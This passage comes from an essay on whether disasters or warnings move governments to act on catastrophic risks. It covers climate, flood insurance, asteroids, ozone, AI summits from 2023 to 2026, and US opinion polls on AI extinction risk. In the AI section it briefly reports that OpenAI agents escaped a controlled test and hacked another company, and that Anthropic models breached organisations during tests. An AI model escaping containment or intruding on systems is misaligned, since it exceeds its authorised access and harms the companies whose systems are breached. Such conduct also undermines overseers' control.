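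Kingdon's and Birkland's theories both allow for policy change without a catastrophe. Kingdon thought that a policy window could also open when a new government took office or a law came up for renewal. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal the possibility of greater future harm, so a warning incident can qualify. Both theories imply that a disaster will lead to little policy change if nobody has a workable proposal ready.

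### When a disaster crowds out policy

Climate disasters are a hard test of the idea that crises produce policy, because repairing the damage does nothing to reduce the long-term risk. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, a working paper from the Grantham Research Institute in London, argue that a severe disaster can even delay mitigation, meaning policy to cut emissions. They model a government that wants to be re-elected and has to divide the country's output between mitigation, reconstruction and what voters consume now. The model works as follows:

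1. A disaster destroys part of the country's output.
2. Voters conclude that more disasters are coming. They overreact, because a vivid event influences them more than the statistical record does.
3. Mitigation therefore looks more valuable, and demand for it rises.
4. The country is now poorer and has to rebuild, so each unit of mitigation requires a more painful sacrifice.
5. The government chooses the mix that swing voters like best. Mitigation rises only if the extra demand outweighs the extra pain.

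In the simplest version, mitigation rises after a disaster if

βακθψ > γδK

The left side is the increase in demand, which depends on how much weight voters give the future (β), how well mitigation reduces climate risk (α), how strongly that risk affects the chance of a disaster (κ), how much voters overreact (θ) and how much a disaster adds to future risk (ψ). The right side is the squeeze on resources, which depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value (γ), the severity of the disaster (δ) and the size of the capital stock (K).

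The worst disasters should be the most likely to reduce mitigation, even though they alarm the most people. Galanis and colleagues, whose model implies this, call it an "attention–policy translation failure". Because lost capital takes years to rebuild, the shortfall in mitigation can last a decade, long after the alarm has faded.

The intuition that rebuilding competes with prevention is sound, but the role of severity is doubtful even within the model. A worse disaster is also more worth preventing, and in the general version of the model, demand for mitigation grows with severity. The algebra also seems to contain an error. Believing that disasters are more likely makes mitigation more attractive only if each unit of mitigation now removes more risk than before. The simplest version assumes that each unit always removes the same amount, so the direct effect on demand should disappear,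 along with the threshold between mild and severe disasters.

Galanis and colleagues illustrate the model with the storms that hit western Europe in early 1990. In Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the number of climate-related disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the national average. Over the following decade, these countries averaged 0.3 fewer mitigation laws than their twelve neighbours, at a time when the average country had only about 0.3 in total. Meanwhile, concern about global warming rose most in the countries where damage was greatest relative to the size of the economy.

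This is thin evidence, and the paper presents it as an illustration rather than a causal test. Finland's extreme year consisted of two recorded disasters. Lowering the threshold to three standard deviations changed the estimate's sign and made it statistically insignificant. Assigning the storms to any year from 1991 to 1996 instead of 1990 gave almost the same estimate, so the data can't tie the slowdown to the storms. The survey question also changed between surveys, from how worried people were to how serious they thought the problem was.

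A larger difficulty is what counted as a mitigation law. Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark were among the first countries to tax carbon, the first two in 1990 and Denmark in 1992. Yet the data show no mitigation law in any of the four countries before 1997.

Other research that Galanis and colleagues review mostly finds that climate disasters make little difference. One study found no significant relationship between disasters and mitigation policy. Another found that Europe's mainstream parties did not pay more attention to the environment after extreme weather. This research suggests that climate disasters don't reliably lead to climate policy, though it remains unclear whether they delay it.

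### Panic and neglect

When a disaster prompts people to protect themselves against the next one, the effect tends to wear off. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) tracked flood insurance across the United States through hundreds of major floods. The share of homeowners with insurance rose by as much as 9 percent in flooded communities, then declined steadily until, after nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. Changes in price don't explain this, because the federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for a home that has flooded.

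People could already have learned most of what the floods showed from public flood maps and decades of records. Insurance purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as one that had. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, whether or not the two places had similar histories of flooding. People seem to have been reacting to the news more than to their own level of risk.

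Some of the decline may be due to people moving rather than forgetting. Gallagher found that insurance returned to its old level faster in places with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were replacing residents who remembered the flood. In the same way, ministers and civil servants who remember a crisis can leave and be replaced by people who don't.

Public health experts call their version of this cycle "panic and neglect". Federal grants to help American states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, to $675 million in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. COVID-19 then killed millions of people. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for more than $80 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. The Pandemic Fund opened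 at the World Bank that year with about $1.4 billion in pledges. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed more than $10 billion a year in outside help.

The neglect continued into 2026, at least in the United States. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that had reached the public fastest during COVID-19, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO. Other WHO members did more, adopting a pandemic agreement in May 2025, though countries could not sign it until they had agreed on an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens.

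A crisis can create opponents of prevention as well as supporters. By the time of the American decisions, many Americans resented lockdowns and vaccine mandates, and distrust of mRNA vaccines had become a political position. Forgetting is a poor explanation for those decisions, since everyone involved remembered the pandemic.

Spending can fall after a crisis for reasons other than neglect. For example, a government that has just built a laboratory doesn't need to build another the next year. Spending also doesn't always return to its old level. American spending on counterterrorism peaked in 2008 and 2009, but in 2017 it was still well above its level before the September 11 attacks. The creation of a cabinet department with a large permanent staff presumably helped keep spending high.

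### Why near misses can lower precaution

People who had experienced near misses took fewer precautions against the next hazard, even though a near miss should alert them to the danger. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because some trees happen to stand in the way.

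The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about a house, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig, each in the path of a storm. Their central finding is that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur then underestimate the danger (quoted by the security writer Schneier in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*), while people who see it as a disaster that almost occurred are more likely to take precautions.

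Most of this research uses hypothetical choices, and the evidence from real evacuations is less consistent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated. The researchers found no sign that this false alarm made people less willing to leave when Fran approached later that year.

The Cuban missile crisis seems to have produced both reactions. It reassured much of the public, but the leaders who had managed it knew more about how close war had come. Within a year they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed the test ban treaty. A near miss may therefore influence policy more when it frightens the people in charge. It can't change public opinion if the public never hears about it, and the Soviet Union kept its 1983 false alarm secret for years.

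### Asteroids: a search that began without a disaster

The search for dangerous asteroids is the clearest case of governments acting on a risk that had not killed anyone in modern times. In 1992, at Congress's request, a NASA team proposed a systematic search for large objects that could hit the Earth. Little happened until July 1994, when fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. During the week of the impacts, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find most of the large objects within ten years.

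This fits Kingdon's theory very well. A proposal was ready when a spectacular event made the problem vivid. But the event harmed no one and took place several hundred million kilometres away.

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across within ten years. The comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 may not have been the only reason. In the spring of 1998 astronomers briefly reported that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and Hollywood was releasing two films about impacts. NASA reached the goal in about 2011, roughly three years late, and spent only a few million dollars on the search in most years.

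In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. Such an object could destroy a city or devastate a region. Congress provided no dedicated funding, and in 2007 NASA said it could not afford a new programme. At the deadline astronomers had found about 40 percent of the estimated total, and in 2025 they had found less than half. Reaching 90 percent requires a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which will cost more than $1 billion and which NASA does not plan to launch before 2027.

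The two targets make a useful comparison because the same agency was searching for the same kind of object, with a numerical goal and a deadline each time. The search came close to its schedule when it cost a few million dollars a year and fell far behind when it needed a billion-dollar telescope. Cost probably explains most of the difference, though kilometre-sized asteroids are also the more frightening threat, which may have contributed.

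NASA's annual budget for its work on near-Earth objects rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The budget reached $40 million in 2014. The explosion may have accelerated the increase, which had already begun.

### Ozone: a treaty before the hole and a treaty after it

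In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed such damage.

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut emissions. Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported severe springtime ozone loss over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

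The convention shows that governments will set up a framework on the strength of a scientific argument, but they accepted binding cuts only after the hole had appeared in the news, which may have influenced them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied that the hole had driven the agreement, since scientists did not yet know what had caused it. Aircraft measurements did not point firmly to CFCs until weeks after the signing. Benedick knew what the negotiators discussed, but he was less well placed to judge how far the news had changed what their governments would accept.

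The ozone hole clearly influenced later policy. Once scientists had established that CFCs caused it, governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs altogether. Even then, they were responding to a measured decline in ozone rather than a wave of skin cancer deaths.

### What the two successes had in common

Four things made asteroids and ozone easier for governments to deal with than most catastrophic risks:

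- **The cost was low.** The first asteroid search was very cheap. Replacing CFCs cost much more, but American officials expected the benefits to the United States alone to far exceed the costs.
- **Few people lost out.** Nobody profits from undiscovered asteroids. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the substitutes.
- **Progress was measurable.** Governments could count asteroids and tonnes of CFCs, so anyone could see whether they were keeping their promises.
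- **Somebody had a permanent job to do.** NASA opened an office for near-Earth objects in 1998, and the ozone treaties have a secretariat and regular scientific assessments.

Whether governments act before a crisis probably depends most on how much action costs and whether powerful groups would lose from it. The 2005 asteroid target was as measurable as the 1998 one and had an office to support it, but the search fell far behind. Pandemic preparedness has had offices and budgets for decades and still goes through cycles of panic and neglect. Emissions are measurable and climate institutions exist, but cutting emissions is expensive and many people stand to lose from it.

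These are only two cases, and people remember them because they went well. The repair of the year-2000 computer bug suggests that governments and companies can act before a disaster even when prevention is expensive. By common estimates, they spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. But they knew exactly when the danger would come, and most organisations were paying to protect their own systems.

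### Whether AI policy needs a catastrophe

Some people who warn about AI think governments could act before a "warning shot", an AI disaster that kills people but leaves most of humanity alive. They point out that concern has been growing for more than fifteen years without one. Job losses could also turn voters against AI, even if systems never escape control. If the public cares about the risk but hasn't been paying attention, public statements or smaller incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, could be enough to prompt action.

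They also argue that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one, rather than to disasters such as Chernobyl and September 11. Politicians could wait for those disasters to happen before acting, because their own lives did not obviously depend on preventing them. A single failure of advanced AI might kill everyone, including the people in power, and it might come without any smaller disaster first. On this view, leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat the threat of war.

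Governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons early, but they responded by racing to build them. Serious proposals for international control came only after Hiroshima, and they failed even though both superpowers said they wanted disarmament. Leaders who fear for their own survival can take a technology seriously and still not give it up, especially if they fear a rival's version more.

The argument also assumes that leaders will believe the warning. One objection is that most people form such beliefs through emotion and visceral experience, and abstract predictions rarely move them. But a fictional experience may be enough. After an advance screening of *The Day After* in October 1983, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. He had other reasons to sign,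 above all a new Soviet leader willing to negotiate, so the film at most made Reagan readier to take that opportunity.

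## Warnings about advanced AI from 2023 to 2026

Governments first took up warnings about AI before anything had gone wrong. In 2023 they held an international summit on the possibility of losing control over AI systems. By early 2025 most preferred to talk about investment. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of outside companies. Pollsters asked Americans about AI throughout this period, so we can roughly compare officials' actions with public opinion.

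### A summit without a disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the most advanced systems.

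Six months later the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test new models.

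No focusing event preceded any of this. ChatGPT did little damage, but it made an abstract possibility much easier to picture, roughly as the comet that struck Jupiter had done for asteroid impacts. The politics were also favourable, because Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted his country to lead on AI safety. This sequence is compatible with Kingdon's theory but not with the cruder claim that governments act only after a disaster.

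In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, and no government had the power to enforce them, so the companies gave up little at the time by making these promises.

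### Paris and the turn to opportunity

France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". President Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI there. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, though the British government complained that the statement did too little to address national security and global governance. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

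Many people who had signed the extinction statement saw this as a retreat from a real danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. The reasons for holding the Bletchley summit still applied, because models were improving quickly and nobody had found a reliable way to control much more capable ones.

Others thought it was overdue. The extinction warnings rested mostly on argument, while governments already faced fraud, biased software and threats to jobs. Some critics had said since 2023 that talk of extinction distracted officials from these harms. Others suspected that rules written for hypothetical dangers would protect the largest companies from competition. European leaders also worried about falling behind America and China.

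The critics were right that in 2023 governments gave a lot of attention to a danger nobody could measure. But no new evidence about that danger explains the change of course, which looks like a response to politics and competition. A new American president had taken office three weeks before the summit and immediately revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones. The change would probably have happened whether or not the warnings were sound.

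Warnings about advanced AI continued to influence policy after the Paris summit. The testing institutes survived under new names, much as Downs would have expected of agencies created in a period of alarm. Warnings also continued outside government, including *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025. American states began to legislate. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In December New York's governor signed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. President Trump opposed such laws and, also in December, ordered federal officials to challenge them in court.

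Neither state needed a disaster to act. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so legislators had a text to work from and a good idea of what he would accept. The eventual law mainly required companies to be transparent, which made it fairly cheap. As with asteroids and ozone, the low cost probably helped it pass.

The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, focused mainly on access to AI and its benefits for poorer countries. More than eighty countries endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States as well as China. The declaration contained no binding commitments, and it drew broader agreement than the one at Bletchley largely because it committed governments to so little. The American delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI.

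### The incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

These were warning incidents because the damage was small and nobody died. They happened suddenly and did enough harm to make the news. They count as focusing events only if they also moved AI up the political agenda.

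The companies responded first. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models. These pauses were voluntary, and the companies set their length.

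Politicians said and did more in September than they had in July. Early that month an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. On September 12 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Trump rejected the idea. Sanders also appeared at a Washington forum with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser from the other end of American politics, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

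On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump, who has called the warnings a "hoax", presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, which left little chance of a quick federal law.

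This outcome fits Kingdon's theory better than it fits the simple idea that a scare produces policy. By September there was a vivid problem, and proposals were ready because companies and state legislators had spent two years working on audits, safety frameworks and incident reports. But the politics were not favourable, at least in the White House. The government adopted the version of those proposals that needed no legislation and bound only those who agreed to it.

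The political response began two months after the July break-in, which suggests that the break-in alone was not enough to cause it. Part of the delay arose because Congress is usually away in August, and OpenAI and outside investigators did not publish their detailed reports until August 26. Research on near misses suggests another reason, which is that their effect depends on how people interpret them. Few members of the public could judge for themselves how close a computer break-in had come to disaster. In September, company heads and departing employees gave them an alarming interpretation, while the president gave them a reassuring one.

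### Repeated measures of opinion

Few pollsters have repeated the same question about AI often enough to show a trend. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI measure opinion at a single point in time.

*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a series of surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group. The Observatory asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts them as aware of existential risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers.

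| Date | Mentioned AI among three causes of extinction |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The question is good because it doesn't suggest the answer. But the survey has only 300 respondents, recruited from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They spend more time online than most Americans and may well hear more about AI, so the headline's claim about "the US public" is too broad. The Observatory calls its method rough and doubts that the 34 percent means much on its own.

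The rise in awareness is more believable than the level, because the survey method stayed the same. With 300 people in each survey, chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point difference, though the true increase could be from about 3 to 17 points. Awareness also seems to have risen faster in 2026, by a little over one point a month, compared with less than half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025.

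The series shows how readily AI comes to mind when people think about extinction. Awareness in this sense differs from both concern and salience as defined earlier, because someone who lists AI third may consider extinction by any cause very unlikely and may rarely think about it.

YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 American adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, found 18 percent very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", almost the same shares as YouGov found in April 2023. Chatbots came into wide use and four AI summits took place between the two surveys.

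Officials moved on while the public was about as worried as before. This counts against using Downs's account to explain Paris, because in his account the public loses interest first and the political system follows. Voters didn't punish officials for moving on, probably because AI was never a priority for most of them, as The Argument's poll suggests. Governments seem to have a good deal of freedom on an issue when public concern is steady but the issue isn't a priority for voters.

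By September 2026, concern had risen among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023. The share of conservatives was nearly unchanged, at 45 percent in 2023 and 44 percent in 2026. About a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal, so if no one else's views changed, the national figure would have risen by only about five points. Some of that rise could have happened by April without showing clearly in a poll with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

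Broader judgements of AI changed less over the summer. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 39 percent of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but it was only three points above August, a difference that could be due to chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March.

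In Australia, the larger shift in opinion probably came before the summer's incidents in the United States. The share of people there who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). These results were already online in late July.

### Why the autumn polls do not conflict

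American polls taken after the September warnings gave results that look hard to reconcile. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which nearly two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. A later poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that only one-third saw a high risk of extinction. The table also includes polls from Quinnipiac, CBS News (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), and the Associated Press with the research centre NORC (covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

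| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15; 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18; 2,051 adults | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30; adults nationwide | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
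| AP-NORC | Autumn; American adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 9–13; 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

The headline figures differ mostly because they count different levels of concern. Quinnipiac's 73 percent includes people who are only somewhat concerned about something that could "potentially" happen. Politico's 63 percent includes everyone who chose "moderate". ABC's 33 percent counts only those who chose the highest level of risk. Counting only the stronger answers gives 38 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who are very concerned, 37 percent in Politico's who think the risk is significant or destruction is almost certain, and 33 percent in ABC's who see a high risk. The three pollsters asked different questions, but each found that roughly one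 in three Americans takes the possibility very seriously.

In the Politico poll, 15 percent called the risk very small, 7 percent said there was none and 15 percent could not answer, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*. The middle answers are harder to interpret, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 40 percent might reasonably call that "moderate", and so might someone who puts it at 5 percent, given what is at stake.

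The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45 percent in April and Quinnipiac's 73 percent does not show that concern rose by that much. Quinnipiac's wording, "threaten human survival", is milder than YouGov's "cause the end of the human race". YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18 percent chose, while only about 2 percent gave Quinnipiac no answer. Some of the gap may be a real increase, but we can't determine how much from these two polls.

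Offering people a list of possible causes of human extinction can lower the share who name AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans chose up to three likely causes from a list, and 55 percent chose nuclear war and 34 percent climate change. YouGov reports that across several Western countries only 9 to 16 percent chose robots or AI. The Observatory found 24 percent in December 2025 without offering a list. Prompting usually raises such figures, but a list also reminds people of other causes, and those who must fill three blank spaces themselves may run out of ideas besides AI. The unusual sample could account for the rest of the difference.

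The AP-NORC result doesn't measure fear of extinction, because a person can think AI is developing too fast for other reasons, such as job losses, deepfakes or electricity bills. About eight in ten adults in that poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce.

Quinnipiac also found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents. In the ABC poll, 73 percent rated AI hacking secure computer systems a "high risk", the largest share for any risk. Something close to this happened in July, so we don't know how many people would have given the same answer in June.

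So far, AI has had no obvious counterpart to the relief that followed the test ban treaty. Ten days after the White House accord, ABC pollsters began asking whether the federal government was doing enough to regulate AI. Two-thirds of respondents said it was not, and 22 percent said it was doing about the right amount. There is no earlier result to compare these with, so the accord may have reassured a few people, but it clearly didn't persuade most that the problem was under control.

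### What moved opinion

The incidents are the best explanation for the rise in awareness, though the evidence is weak. The Observatory's latest figure seems to date from late August, after the July disclosures and before the September statements by company heads. The Observatory suspects that awareness rose because of faster progress in AI combined with what it calls the "rogue AI summer". But its previous survey was in December, so anything in the first eight months of 2026 could have contributed.

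Nobody can say how much the company heads' warnings added to public concern. Politico's poll began the day after Amodei's essay was published, and the other four in the table came later, so all five surveyed a public that had heard about both the incidents and the warnings. The two Reuters/Ipsos results come closest to a before-and-after comparison, and they differ by three points on a question about AI's effect on society.

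The warnings reached people. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. This is surprising, because 74 percent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders. Perhaps people are more likely to believe an executive when he says something that could hurt his company.

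Political leaders may influence public concern more than executives do. Trump has dismissed the danger, and conservatives are no more worried than they were in 2023, while liberals are much more worried. This fits research by Brulle and colleagues on climate opinion, which suggests that voters follow the signals of politicians they trust. However, 60 percent of Trump voters still told Politico's pollsters that they saw at least a moderate risk, and liberals may simply distrust an industry that has grown close to Trump.

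Fear of job losses was already widespread, so it can't explain a sudden change. In YouGov's April survey, 64 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs. CBS News polled 2,064 adults in mid-May, and its *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that a majority had held that view for the past year. Other fears were also high that spring. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, described in Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 52 percent feared that AI would harm politics and 50 percent that it would harm the economy. These worries help explain why so many people already disliked AI when the agents got loose. In April, 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI.

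Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, are a more recent grievance. In the October ABC poll, 66 percent opposed building more of them in the United States, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that this opposition and the fear of extinction are separate objections to the same industry. That seems logically right, since a data centre can raise a town's electricity prices whether or not AI ever threatens anyone's life. But the same people may still tend to hold both objections. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose a local data centre (81 to 58 percent) and to see a high risk of extinction (40 to 24 percent). The share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's environmental effects also rose from about half in 2025 to two-thirds in September 2026, according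 to an AP poll reported by Common Dreams.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's June poll, worried that only a crisis would make AI salient to voters. Data centres have become a leading issue in the November midterm elections without a crisis, because they are visible, local and easy to vote against. Opposition to them could lead to limits on AI that the extinction warnings never brought about. But this opposition may not last, as the protests against nuclear fallout showed. People who oppose AI because of their electricity bills may lose interest once somebody else pays for the power.

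## What expired predictions do to credibility

Few of the dates predicted for an AI catastrophe have arrived yet. Dated climate warnings go back much further, and many of their dates have passed. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and the problems they create for scientists' credibility. They collected 79 forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the work, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, 48 of these (61 percent) had expired, meaning the date had passed without the predicted event.

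About 43 percent of the forecasts Rode and Fischbeck studied mentioned no uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81 percent of their forecasts, compared with less than half for everyone else. But forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence, measured by the number of search results. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may favour non-scientists because of a bias against uncertainty rather than against science.

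The link between confidence and reach is only a correlation. Rode and Fischbeck single out Prince Charles, now King Charles III, for repeated failed forecasts, but his forecasts would have drawn many search results however he had phrased them. A confident forecast that fails also attracts people who enjoy mocking it, and their pages add to the number of results. Whatever the reason, anyone who searches for old predictions will find the overconfident ones more easily, so the record looks worse than it is.

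The forecasts varied widely in how far away they put the catastrophe, although the average was similar before 2000 (22 years) and afterwards (21 years). Only 11 of the forecasts date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones must have expired within about two decades. A smaller number of very distant dates must have raised the average.

### Forecasts that people can only see fail

Rode and Fischbeck's main point is that people can observe a truly apocalyptic forecast only when it fails, because nobody would be left to credit the forecaster if it came true. A list of past forecasts of this kind will therefore contain only failures, even if some of the forecasters had identified a serious danger.

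Strictly, this applies only to forecasts of human extinction. A famine or an ecosystem collapse would leave many survivors, so when the predicted date passes without one, the public can fairly count that against the forecaster.

Some warnings give a deadline for action instead of a date for the disaster. In March 2009, Prince Charles said that the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. Nothing dramatic happened when the 100 months ran out in 2017. That doesn't support his warning, but it doesn't refute it either, because the damage could have become unavoidable without yet being visible. Most listeners probably took him to mean that the world would end in 2017. The deadline was not much use even to those who understood him correctly, because no observation could contradict it.

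### How much trust a miss should cost

How much a listener should lower their trust after a failed forecast depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a warner is well informed about when a catastrophe will happen. Suppose also that when an informed warner calls a catastrophe "near certain by year X", it happens by then 95 percent of the time, and when an uninformed warner says the same, it happens 1 percent of the time.

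Year X then passes quietly. There was a 5 percent chance of that if the warner was informed and a 99 percent chance if not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the listener's trust should fall to

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05

If the warner had instead put the chance at 10 percent, a quiet year would have been likely either way, and trust would hardly move:

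(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

The same method gives the listener's trust if the catastrophe does happen and leaves survivors to judge:

| What the warner said | Trust if the date passes quietly | Trust if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Near certain by year X" (95%) | 5% | 99% |
| "As likely as not by year X" (50%) | 34% | 98% |
| "A 10 percent chance by year X" | 48% | 91% |

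If the event happens, trust in a cautious warner rises almost as high as trust in one who was nearly certain. About 31 separate expired forecasts of 10 percent would damage trust as much as a single expired forecast of near certainty.

Listeners who start with different levels of trust in a warner can reasonably disagree about how credible the warner is after the same failed prediction. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the warner was informed should still be 31 percent sure after a nearly certain prediction fails. If the warner then sets a new date with the same confidence and is wrong again, that figure should drop to about 2 percent.

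The calculation holds only if listeners remember the probability. Someone who hears "a 10 percent chance by 2035" and remembers only "2035" will think the prediction failed if 2035 passes without a catastrophe.

An expired prediction measures only how much the warner knows about timing. In 1960 the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. He was wrong about the decade, but the Cuban missile crisis two years later suggests that he was right to be worried. He should lose most of his authority on dates but only some of his authority on the danger. Rode similarly argues that when someone ties a sound prediction from climate science, such as rising seas, to a dramatic consequence that doesn't follow, the public may unfairly come to doubt the sound prediction as well.

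### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

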